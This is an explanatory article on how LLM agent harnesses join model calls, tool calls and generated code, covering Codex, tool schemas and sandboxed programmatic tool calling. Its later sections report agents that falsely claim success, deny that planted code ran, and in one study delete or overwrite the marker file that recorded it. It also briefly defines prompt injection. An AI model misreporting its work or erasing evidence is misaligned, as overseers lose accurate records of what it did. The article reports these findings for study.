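# Planner loops in LLM agents: how model calls, tool calls and generated code are joined

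## What an agent's planner loop is

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task in several steps. The program sends the model some text and reads the reply. If the reply requests an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, the program performs it, adds the outcome to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model replies with an answer instead of a request. This cycle is the agent's planner loop, which many programmers call the agent loop.

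In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft write the planner loop in only eight lines of pseudocode. But those lines connect a model whose replies vary from run to run with software that can delete files and send email, and with websites and inboxes that neither the model nor the program controls. Most of what is hard to predict about agents comes from that connection.

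### The model call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a model call in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first splits the input text, or prompt, into tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary. The model takes the whole sequence of numbers and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Then it turns the numbers back into text. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different replies.

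The model keeps no memory of a call after it ends. For a second call to build on the first, its input must include the earlier text as well as anything new. Codex sends the entire history with every request. OpenAI also lets programs refer to an earlier exchange by an identifier. The company's servers then supply the old text, so the model still receives the history as input.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. A chat seldom gets near the limit, but an agent may. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message, and each call lengthens the next prompt.

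### Messages and tools

Programs store the text exchanged with the model as a conversation, an ordered list of messages that each have a role. Costa and colleagues use four roles. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, a user message holds the task, assistant messages hold what the model wrote, and tool messages hold the results of the actions it requested. Before each model call, software joins the whole list into a single string, with markers separating the messages.

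A message's role is supposed to determine its priority. In OpenAI's interface, Bolin explains, system messages should take priority over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. The model receives the messages as one long string and has learned, more or less reliably, to follow this order. The call itself doesn't enforce the order, so an agent is open to prompt injection, where it obeys instructions hidden in text it should only have read.

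A tool is a function that the model can request. The program puts a description of the function in the prompt, but not its code. The description gives the tool's name, what it does and the inputs it accepts. Codex's main tool, for example, is called "shell" and is described as running a command on the computer and returning the output. It accepts a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit, but only the command is required. To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured text with the tool's name and the chosen inputs, such as a command that prints the contents of README.md. The text that the function returns, here the contents of the file, is called the tool result.

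### Who acts

When a model makes a tool call, it only produces more tokens. Another program has to recognize the call in the reply, extract the tool's name and inputs, and run the function. Costa and colleagues write that it is up to the application whether to run the call. Their formal definitions reflect this separation. They define a model as a function that takes messages and tool descriptions and returns either a tool call or a reply in ordinary language. Only their definition of a tool includes something that can change, because a tool takes the current state of the data it works on and returns a new state along with a result.

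If the model writes that it has deleted a file but makes no tool call, or makes the call and the program discards it, the file is still there. If the program runs every call without checking it first, any bad call the model happens to sample can have real effects.

The software around the model is usually called the harness, though many papers prefer "scaffold". It includes the loop, the prompts, the tools, the limits and the permissions. Most real harnesses run some of the actions a model requests, but not all. Codex, for example, runs its shell tool in a sandbox, which restricts which folders the agent can write to and whether it can use the network. Codex also has rules for when to ask the user's permission. The sandbox covers only the shell tool, however. Users can connect other tools from outside servers, and Bolin notes that those servers must supply their own safeguards. A bad request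 could therefore do no damage through one tool but a lot through another.

The planner is the part of the harness that decides what happens next. Costa and colleagues allow it three options: query the model, call a tool, or finish and respond to the user. Despite its name, a planner doesn't need to plan ahead. Their basic planner only passes each tool call on for execution, passes each result back to the model, and finishes when the model stops requesting tools. With a planner like that, the model's text determines every decision the harness formally makes.

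### Chatbot, pipeline, agent

Many programs that call language models are not agents. Suppose someone wants to send their manager a summary of recent emails about a project (an example from Costa and colleagues).

With a plain chatbot, the user finds the emails, pastes them into the chat and asks for a summary. The model writes one, and the user reads it, perhaps asks for a shorter version, and sends it. The user writes every other message and takes every action outside the chat.

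A programmer could automate the job with a fixed pipeline. The program searches the mailbox for the project's name, gives the results to the model with an instruction to summarize them, and emails the model's reply to an address in the settings. No person needs to step in, but the code fixes the order of the steps and the number of model calls. The model could write a bad summary, but it can't change who receives it.

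An agent gets the request and tools for searching, reading and sending mail. The model might search first, then try another word if it finds nothing. It might open an attachment or look through old messages to work out who the manager is. Because each model output determines what runs next, the number of calls isn't known in advance, and a wrong guess about the manager's address sends the summary to the wrong person.

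People accept this because, for many tasks, no one can write the pipeline in advance. Another of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The steps depend on what is on the list, which the programmer hasn't seen. In an agent, the model reads the list and chooses the next action based on it.

A turn is everything between a user's message and the reply, and an iteration is one model call plus the actions it requests. A turn takes one iteration in a plain chatbot but may take hundreds in an agent. As Bolin remarks, a programming agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine. In its reply, the agent may only mention that the work is done.

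The borders between chatbots, pipelines and agents are not sharp. Many chatbots now have tools, and a pipeline can include an agent as one of its stages. A program's behaviour depends on how much the model's output controls the order of events.

### Where the loop came from

Costa and colleagues credit two papers with making the loop popular. The earlier one, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), showed a model a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate, and let it continue the pattern on new problems. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with the thoughts removed. The average across the ReAct prompts was 57%. *On the Brittle Foundations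 of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes such gains to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, and finds that replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to the prompting method, but it doesn't apply to the loop itself. The other paper, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta, February 2023), had a model insert tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. When the trained model wrote a call, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. With a calculator among its tools, the model solved 40.4% of one set of arithmetic word problems, against 14.8% with tool calls switched off. Crediting *Toolformer* with the loop is a little generous, because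 it allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools forever, and the model could not use one tool's result as the input to another.

Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to an outside environment might take harmful actions, and they limited their experiments to Wikipedia and a mock shop where it could not make real purchases. A few months later, on March 30, 2023, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT, a free program built on OpenAI's new model GPT-4. It could browse the web and manage files, and the company advertised that it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also made frequent mistakes, ran up bills because every step was a paid call to GPT-4, and was notorious for repeating the same subtask. Yao and colleagues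 had already seen their model repeat earlier thoughts and actions and fail to break the repetition, though on factual questions their harness stopped it after five or seven steps.

### Agents in late 2026

Such loops are now in everyday use. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In July, OpenAI reported a combined 10 million users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its new agent for office tasks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September the two had passed 35 million, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. All these figures come from OpenAI and cover only its own products. The September figure equals about 3%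 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so agents are still far less common than chat.

Both products run on the same harness, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference. Changing that program could therefore change how tens of millions of people's agents behave, even if the model stayed the same.

This makes it awkward to ask how "the model" will behave. Engineers can read the harness line by line, and researchers can test the model on thousands of prompts. But in use, the model's output determines what the harness runs, the files and websites the harness accesses determine what comes back, and all of that goes into the next prompt. It is unclear how much anyone can predict about behaviour that comes from a model, a program and an environment acting on each other.

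## How one human prompt becomes a long conversation

The program around the model is the easiest part of an agent to examine, and its core fits on half a page. Costa and colleagues divide it into two functions, the planning loop and the planner. The planning loop handles all interaction outside the program by querying the model, running tools and answering the user. The planner chooses which of these three actions to take, and programmers can replace it without changing the loop.

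### The planning loop

Rewritten in the style of the programming language Python, the planning loop looks like this:

```
1   def loop(state, data, message):
2       state, action = planner(state, message)
3       if action is Query(history, tools):
4           reply = model(history, tools)
5           return loop(state, data, reply)
6       if action is MakeCall(tool, inputs):
7           data, result = tool(data, inputs)
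8           return loop(state, data, Tool(result))
9       if action is Finish(answer):
10          return answer
```

The loop takes the state, the data and a message as inputs (line 1). The state is whatever the planner remembers. The data, which Costa and colleagues call the datastore, is everything the tools can read or change, such as files, a mailbox or a bank account. The message is the newest one in the conversation and has one of four types: User, Tool, ToolCall or Assistant. For simplicity, the User message includes the system message. Tool messages hold results. The model writes the other two types, using ToolCall messages to request a tool and Assistant messages to reply in ordinary language.

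In line 2, the planner receives its state and the newest message, and returns an updated state and an action. If the action is Query (line 3), the loop sends the model a list of messages and tool descriptions (line 4), then repeats with the model's reply as the newest message (line 5). If the action is MakeCall (line 6), the loop runs the tool, which may change the data and returns some text (line 7), then repeats with that text as the newest message (line 8). If the action is Finish (line 9), the loop ends and gives the user the answer (line 10).

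Only line 7 can change the data. The model in line 4 doesn't receive the data, so its only information about a file comes from earlier messages.

The pseudocode treats the model as a function that always gives the same reply to the same messages, but real models sample their replies. It also assumes that only the agent changes the data during a run. In a shared project, a colleague might edit a file just after the agent has read it, and the conversation would still contain the old version.

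### The basic planner

The simplest useful planner is about as short:

```
1   def basic_planner(state, message):
2       state = state + [message]
3       if message is User or Tool:
4           return state, Query(state, all_tools)
5       if message is ToolCall(tool, inputs):
6           return state, MakeCall(tool, inputs)
7       if message is Assistant(answer):
8           return state, Finish(answer)
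```

The planner's state (line 1) is the conversation so far, and line 2 adds the newest message to the end. After a user's message or a tool result, the planner queries the model with the whole conversation and all the tools (lines 3 and 4). It passes tool calls on for execution (lines 5 and 6) and finishes after an ordinary reply (lines 7 and 8).

This planner checks only the type of the newest message, so a call that reads a file and a call that deletes a folder both go through lines 5 and 6.

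If the model makes *n* tool calls, one at a time, the harness queries it *n* + 1 times and the conversation ends with 2*n* + 2 messages: the user's request, a call and a result for each tool use, and the final answer. A run with 100 tool calls therefore produces 202 messages, including one written by a person. Every query contains all the messages so far, so real harnesses reuse earlier computation and shorten long conversations, and some planners keep tool results out of the message list altogether.

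### A request to Codex

Bolin follows a Codex request in which the user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". (A README is the file that introduces a software project.) Codex puts up to four other items ahead of the user's message before the model receives it. The table lists every item in the turn in order.

| Item | Role or type | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about the sandbox and about asking permission | developer | OpenAI's programmers, as a template that Codex fills in |
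| Extra instructions from a settings file (optional) | developer | Whoever wrote the settings, usually the user |
| Standing instructions from several sources (optional) | user | People, before the run |
| The current folder and the user's command shell | user | Codex |
| The request for a diagram | user | The user |
| Reasoning before the first action | reasoning | The model |
| A call to the shell tool to print README.md | function call | The model |
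| The contents of README.md | function call output | Whoever wrote the README |
| Any further reasoning, calls and outputs | as above | The model and the tools |
| A closing message about the new diagram | assistant | The model |

The user typed one of these items. The settings and standing instructions may also be in the user's own words, but Codex inserts them automatically. An item's role only roughly indicates where its text came from, since three items have the role "user" and one of them is a description of the current folder that no user wrote.

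OpenAI's server places three more items before the list. One is a system message that OpenAI controls. Codex supplies the other two, which are the tool descriptions and basic instructions for the model.

The model's first reply consists of a reasoning item and a function call, which is OpenAI's term for a tool call. Codex receives a readable summary of the reasoning, along with encrypted content that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Codex has to send the reasoning item back with the next query. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, requires this of any program that uses OpenAI's reasoning models with tools. So the conversation can contain text from the model that neither the user nor the harness can read.

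The function call contains the name of the shell tool, a command that prints README.md, and an identifier that begins with "call_8675309". Codex runs the command and adds the output to the conversation with the same identifier, to match each result to its call. Costa and colleagues omit identifiers from their pseudocode because each result there directly follows its call.

Codex then queries the model again, this time with eight items. The first five are unchanged from the first request (Bolin's example includes both optional ones), and the last three are new.

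Bolin then skips to the closing message, where the model reports adding a diagram. A real run would need at least one more tool call first, since printing a file doesn't change it. The closing message contains no tool call, so the loop ends and the user can type again. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Codex appends the closing message and the complaint to everything before them, and a second turn begins.

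### How a model writes a tool call

Codex receives a function call already separated into fields. With most commercial models, the company's servers extract these fields from the model's tokens. The format of these tokens is public for gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI (2025) explains this format, called Harmony, in a guide.

Each message in this format consists of a start token, a header, a separator token, the content and an end token. To call a weather tool, the model names the tool as the recipient in the header, marks the content as JSON, and writes the inputs, such as a location field with the value "San Francisco". Then it produces a token that means "call". When this token appears, the software stops sampling and runs the tool. It adds the result as a new message under the tool's name, writes the opening of another assistant message, and lets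 the model continue from there.

A different token marks the end of a final answer, and it also stops the sampling. In the pseudocode, the choice between MakeCall and Finish depends on which of the two tokens the model samples.

All this works only if the surrounding software writes and reads the format correctly. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a wrongly formatted prompt can cause cascading problems and at the very least makes function calling worse.

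The software can also misread the model's output. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on the forum of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, describes one such failure. The agent handled questions that needed a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed about five or more, it at some point produced a raw tool call, which the software treated as the final answer, ending the run early. The developer who posted it hadn't found the cause after weeks of trying. This is a single report, but the basic planner would fail the same way, because it treats a tool call it doesn't recognize as an Assistant message, which means Finish.

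### Checking the inputs

A schema is the part of a tool's description that covers its inputs. The schema for a weather tool might require a location as text and allow only Celsius or Fahrenheit as the unit. The model receives the schema in its prompt and usually follows it, but OpenAI's Harmony guide notes that this only influences the model and doesn't guarantee that the output will fit the schema.

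Constrained decoding can guarantee that a tool call matches its schema. Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid text and samples only from those. If the schema allows only two units, the model can't write a third. OpenAI offers this as "strict mode" and recommends always turning it on. Strict mode requires the schema to forbid extra fields and mark every field as required, so programmers have to represent an optional input as a required field that can be null (empty).

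Codex's shell tool has strict mode turned off, which allows calls that don't match the tool's schema. In Bolin's example, the schema specifies a list for the command, but the call gives a single string. This is probably just a shortcut in a blog post, but a harness that doesn't use strict mode has to be ready for such calls.

A call can also fit its schema and still be wrong. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, changed its rules because of this problem. The proposal for the change, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, gives the example of a tool that books flights. A schema can specify the format of a date, but it can't require the date to be in the future. When users of the programming tool Cursor gave only a day and a month, it typically sent a date in 2024, and then sent the same request three times. The error message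 went to the surrounding program and never entered the conversation, so nothing in the model's input showed that the date was wrong.

The proposal's solution was to return such errors as tool results. The July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that programs give the model any error from inside a tool, such as an invalid date or the failure of another service, so that it can correct its next call. Programs may also pass on errors in the request itself, such as the name of a tool that doesn't exist, but a model is less likely to recover from those. The basic planner treats an error like any other Tool message and queries the model again. Whether the agent recovers depends on how the model interprets the text.

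Some model replies can't be run because they don't follow the required format. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small programming agent built for teaching and research. Ark uses three labelled lines (a thought, an action and the input to that action) instead of a model's built-in format for tool calls. Models sometimes leave out the action or answer in free text. They also sometimes add an "observation", the label reserved for a tool's output, and so write the result of a tool that hasn't run yet. In each case Ark sends the model a reminder of the format, which is another message that no person typed. If the second reply is also invalid, Ark stops. Valente began with two freely downloadable Qwen models and replaced them with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, partly because the Qwen models didn't follow the format reliably.

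Ark fixes some of the model's mistakes itself. If the model proposes a correct change to a file but miscounts the lines it affects, Ark recomputes the count before applying the change, so what it applies differs slightly from what the model wrote.

Models can also request several tool calls in a single reply, and OpenAI advises programmers to assume that they will. Identifiers are then essential for matching each result to its request. Calling tools in parallel saves model calls, but the model has to write all the inputs before it receives any results, so no call can use another's result. Costa and colleagues' loop makes one call at a time, and they leave parallel calls for later work. OpenAI's interface lets programmers limit the model to one call per reply, require at least one, or force it to use a particular tool.

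### What the agent reports and what it has done

Line 10 of the planning loop returns only the answer. Any changes the tools made remain in the files or the database. A run therefore leaves two records, which Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls the transcript and the outcome. For example, a travel agent program may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

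The model learns the outcome of a tool call only from what the tool returns, which is sometimes very little. Costa and colleagues print a run in which a user asks the agent to add Alice to whichever channel has the fewest messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. The tool that adds her returns an empty result, and the model then tells the user that Alice is in the channel. She probably is, but the only evidence in the conversation is that the tool returned no error.

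Sometimes the model has to maintain the link between the two records itself. Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a server can't use the connection to determine which calls belong together. When an agent creates a shopping basket, for example, the server returns an identifier, and the model has to copy it from the conversation into every later call. If the identifier drops out of the conversation, the server still stores the basket and its contents, but the agent may be unable to access them.

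Closing messages are often wrong about the outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where researchers can check the database afterwards. Of the failed runs by agents designed to signal when they are done, 75.8% included a false claim of success. The design probably contributes to this, because an agent that ends its runs by announcing success will tend to do so even when it has failed. Some agents reported that the task was complete after reading data without changing any. Language models used as judges were often misled because they took confident wording as evidence of success.

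A report can also be wrong even when there is reasonable evidence for it. Ark failed two of the ten programming tasks that Valente gave it, and in both cases its changes passed all the tests available to it but failed hidden tests. In one, Ark had renamed a function but left another part of the program using the old name.

The state of the environment at the end of a run can mislead, as the agent's report can. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studies folders in which a planted file can run in place of a software module with the same name. Agents triggered the planted code in 62 trials, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 of the final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The code left a marker file, but an agent using the model gpt-5.6-luna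 deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of its task in another. The researchers had to compare the agents' commands with a separate history of file changes to find out what had happened.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) sensibly recommends that a harness not rely only on a model's account of its own progress when it can work out that progress from events it has recorded. The model's account is still useful for diagnosing a run.

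### What the loop leaves to the model

The whole loop in Ark is 18 lines long. It starts with an empty memory, calls the model to get a tool request, runs the tool, stores the request with its result, and repeats this up to a fixed number of times. When the model requests the "finish" tool, a separate function checks the proposed change. Depending on the result, the loop returns the answer or continues. Ark can therefore reject an attempt to finish, which the basic planner can't do.

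The rest of the program is much longer, at about 1,450 lines. The largest file repairs, checks and applies changes to code, and others handle the model's replies, the tools and the logs. Valente concludes that most of the complexity of a programming agent is outside the loop. Codex and OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, are far bigger than Ark, but he finds that they use the same type of loop, in which the model picks every tool.

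Within the iteration limit, those 18 lines let the model choose which tools to run, in what order and with what inputs, and when to propose that the work is done. Other parts of Ark restrict the effects of these choices. Ark works on a copy of the project, keeps its file tools inside that copy, always runs tests with the same command, and asks the user before applying a change.

Many other rules exist only as requests in the system prompt, which has grown from 13 lines in the first version to 33 and is longer than the loop. For example, Valente noticed that the model sometimes changed files it had never read, so he added an instruction to read each file before changing it. This instruction makes the mistake less likely, but a check in the code could have ruled it out, because Ark already keeps a list of the files the model has read.

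Ark's runs were surprisingly alike, given how much the loop leaves open. Each of the ten tasks took between 6 and 10 tool calls. In six of them, Ark listed the files, read some, proposed a change, applied it and ran the tests, in that order. Nothing in the 18 lines sets that order, which came from the model, its prompt and the tasks. Valente ran each task only once, and all ten were small jobs on the same miniature online shop, so other agents may be much less regular.

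## Generated code in place of separate tool calls

In the basic loop, the model writes a request for every tool call, and every result goes into the conversation. Many harnesses now let the model write a short program instead. The harness runs the program, and only what it prints goes back into the conversation. A program that serves as the model's next action is called a code action. If the program can also call the agent's tools as functions, the method is called programmatic tool calling.

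Usually no person has read the program before it runs, so the harness normally runs it in a sandbox.

### One task done both ways

In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in November 2025, a user asks which members of a team went over their travel budget in the third quarter. The agent has one tool that lists the people in a department, one that returns a person's expenses, and one that returns the budget for a job level. The team has 20 people, each with 50 to 100 expense lines. Suppose the people are spread over three job levels.

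With separate calls, the agent has to list the team once, then fetch three budgets and 20 sets of expenses. At one tool call per reply, that takes 24 tool calls and 25 model calls. Between 1,000 and 2,000 expense lines enter the conversation, and the model has to add them up itself. Each model call includes the whole conversation, so the model receives most of these lines many times. If the agent fetches the expenses last, the first person's lines are in 20 model calls, the second person's in 19, and so on. At 75 lines per person, the model's inputs contain 15,750 expense lines in total.

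With programmatic tool calling, the model can write a program like this one, which is a simplified version of Anthropic's:

```
1   team = get_team_members("engineering")
2   budgets = {}
3   for level in {person["level"] for person in team}:
4       budgets[level] = get_budget_by_level(level)
5   for person in team:
6       items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
7       total = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
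8       limit = budgets[person["level"]]["travel_limit"]
9       if total > limit:
10          print(person["name"], total, limit)
```

The program lists the team (line 1) and fetches one budget per job level (lines 2 to 4). For each person, it fetches the expenses, adds them up and finds the limit (lines 5 to 8). It prints a line only for people over the limit (lines 9 and 10), which in Anthropic's example means two or three people. The agent needs one model call to write the program and another to turn the output into an answer.

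| | Separate calls, one per reply | Separate calls in parallel | One program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Tool calls | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Expense lines in the conversation | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | None |
| What adds up the expenses | The model | The model | Python |

Anthropic says a program with 20 or more tool calls saves 19 or more model calls, but that assumes the model would otherwise make the tool calls one at a time. A model that requests all the budgets and expenses in a single reply needs only three model calls. Compared with that, the program saves one model call, and its main benefit is keeping the expense lines out of the conversation.

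Keeping intermediate results out of the model's input also has a drawback. Line 7 adds up everything the expenses tool returns, as Anthropic's original program does. If the tool also returned the price of a laptop, the program would count it towards the travel limit. With separate calls, the laptop would be in the model's input, and the model might leave it out of the total. With generated code, the model's input contains only a name and two numbers, which don't reveal the mistake. Anthropic advises against the technique when the model should reason about all the intermediate results, but it can be hard to know in advance whether a task requires that.

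### Inside the sandbox

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the company's current guide for programmers, explains how a program can call tools that run elsewhere. Claude's program runs in a container, a type of sandbox, on Anthropic's servers, while the developer's own software still runs the tools. When the program reaches line 6, it pauses, and the server sends the developer's software a request for one person's expenses. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues from where it stopped. This happens 20 times without a model call, in effect creating a second loop inside line 7 of the planning loop.

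Each request has a "caller" field that shows whether it came directly from the model or from a program, and identifies the program if there was one. The developer can set which tools a program may call. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar service in which the model writes JavaScript and the developer decides whether the model can call each tool directly, from a program, or both.

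If a tool takes longer than about four minutes, Claude's program receives a timeout error, and Claude typically tries the call again. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but repeating a payment that went through slowly might pay someone twice, so it makes sense that Anthropic recommends calling tools from code for operations that are safe to repeat. Programs also can't call tools in strict mode, so developers lose the guarantee that a call's inputs match the tool's schema.

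The web infrastructure company Cloudflare uses much smaller sandboxes. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes a harness that starts a new sandbox for every program within milliseconds and discards it afterwards. The sandbox has no internet access, and a program can affect the outside world only by calling the agent's tools. Those calls go back through the harness, which holds the access keys and adds them to each request, so the program never has a key that it could leak.

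A shell tool like the one in Codex also lets a model write programs. A shell command can do anything the sandbox allows, such as starting other software or contacting any website the network settings permit, whereas a program in Cloudflare's design can reach only the services on a list of tools.

Running generated code adds work for developers. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, also from November 2025, notes that generated code needs a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring more than direct tool calls do.

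### Variables that outlast a program

Cloudflare's harness discards a program's variables along with its sandbox. Other harnesses keep the same interpreter (the software that executes the code) running between code actions, so later programs can use variables from earlier ones.

Suppose the user of the budget agent then asks who spent the most on hotels. In a persistent interpreter, the variable `team` still contains all 20 people, so the next program can reuse it. But `items` contains only the last person's expenses, because line 6 overwrites it for each person. The agent would have to fetch the other 19 sets again, unless the first program had stored them.

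*CaveAgent* (2026) builds its design around this kind of storage. Its Python interpreter holds the data, functions and imported modules for the whole run, and the conversation contains only short descriptions of them and references to them. Every later program can therefore use a large table that takes up only a few words in the model's input.

If the interpreter resets after every step, data survives only by passing through the conversation. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) compares this setup with a persistent interpreter. In the resetting setup, the prompt's worked examples show the model printing its data and rebuilding it in the next program. In the persistent setup, the examples reuse the variables, and the prompt forbids pasting old code again. If a program refers to a variable that no longer exists, the harness returns Python's error message as an ordinary result,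 and the model can repair the program. The harness runs only the first program in each reply, but a model that writes two may continue as if both had run.

With a persistent interpreter, the conversation is a less complete record of the run, because variables carry over from one program to the next. A later program may be one line that sorts `team`, and a reader of the conversation can't tell what `team` contains unless an earlier program printed it. Conversely, after a sandbox expires, the conversation may still refer to variables that no longer exist.

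### From arithmetic to actions

The first of these programs were meant to fix bad arithmetic and had nothing to do with tools. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave word problems to OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model that shares its name with today's agent. The model wrote a Python program for an interpreter to run, instead of working out the answer in words. This raised the share of correct answers on a standard set of school maths problems from 65.6% to 72.0%. The researchers then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The programs still solved 61.2% of the problems, but reasoning in words solved only 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 cases they checked, the worded reasoning was nearly the same for small and large numbers, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than in the choice of what to calculate.

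*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed much the same idea in the same month. It reported an average gain of about 12% over reasoning in words across eight sets of maths and finance questions.

Gao and colleagues ran each program once, at the end, and took its output as the answer. They noted that one could run a program in pieces and feed the results back to the model, but didn't try it. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an agent that uses this feedback and named the approach CodeAct. Each action is a piece of Python code, and its output or error message goes into the conversation before the model writes the next piece.

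"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 models on 82 tasks that usually need several tools, with up to ten iterations per task. The models wrote their actions as Python, as plain text in a fixed format, or as JSON, the structured format that most tool calls use. Code had the highest success rate, sometimes jointly, for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed an average of 5.5 iterations with code, compared with 7.6 or 7.7 with the other formats. These tests are the source of the often repeated claim that code achieves up to 20% more success with up to 30% fewer actions.

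Not every model did better with code. Most of the freely downloadable models solved less than 5% of the tasks in any format, and the best of them did slightly better with JSON. Claude Instant, a small commercial model, solved 31.7% with JSON but only 20.7% with code. Code mainly helped models that could already write it well, and few could in early 2024.

### How much code saves

Varda and Pai argue that code suits models better than tool calls because their training data contains code from millions of real projects, but only a small number of artificial tool calls. The argument is plausible, though it gets weaker as companies train their models on more tool calls. Wang and colleagues had already found that commercial models handled JSON well, and suspected that the models had been specially trained to do so.

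The largest reductions in token use that vendors report come from giving the model fewer tool descriptions. Cloudflare's services have more than 2,500 functions that outside programs can call. Carey reports in *Code Mode* (February 2026) that describing them all as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare instead gives the model two tools that accept code, one to search the list of functions and one to call them, and their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. In an example from Anthropic, loading only the necessary descriptions cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

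Much of this reduction in token use is possible without generated code. A harness can let the model search for ordinary tools and load their descriptions when it needs them. In another of Anthropic's examples, this reduces the tokens used before work begins from about 77,000 to 8,700.

Code has a clearer advantage when results are large. If an agent uses separate calls to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one app to another, the model has to read the transcript as the result of one call and write it out again as the input to the next. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. A program can pass the transcript from one function to the other without the model reading it or writing it out.

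Measured savings are smaller than those in the headline examples. On complex research tasks, Anthropic found that average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. In a later test with 75 project-management tools, billed input tokens fell 38% with no change in accuracy, according to the company's guide. But on simulated customer-service tasks, where agents make only one or two calls at a time, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. A program can't save a model call if the model has to read each result before deciding what to do next.

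In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) asked whether programming agents should have any tools besides code execution. In July 2026, they compared three sets of tools: the agent's usual set, a shell with tools for reading and searching files, and a single tool that ran Python and shell code in a persistent interpreter. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks of their own and 100 real software problems from SWE-bench, a standard test for programming agents. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set.

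The table compares the code-only set with the cheaper of the other two.

| Agent | Tasks | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Computation | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Codex | Computation | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Claude Code | Software problems | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Codex | Software problems | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is significant either. The agents could run code with all three sets, so the experiment shows only the effect of removing other tools, not whether code is better than JSON.

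On software problems, Codex made almost the same number of model calls with either set of tools (18.0 and 18.2), but it saved money with programs because they printed less. A broad search with its usual tools could return about 40,000 characters, the most the harness allowed, whereas programs could narrow the search or cut the output. Claude Code had to write a Python script for each file change instead of using its editing tool, and it produced 40% more output tokens. Much of its extra cost came from tasks that it failed anyway. On problems that agents usually solved with all three sets, the cost difference fell to 4.1%.

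Yang and colleagues say their savings depend on the persistent interpreter. They couldn't switch off all of Codex's other tools, so they told the model in the prompt not to use them. The model almost never used them, at least in the tool calls they could count.

### Whether agents get more right

The broadest comparison of code and JSON comes from the consultancy PwC. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) tested five Anthropic and nine OpenAI models on 309 entries from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. In the code version, the model received a Python function for each tool and wrote one program that called those functions.

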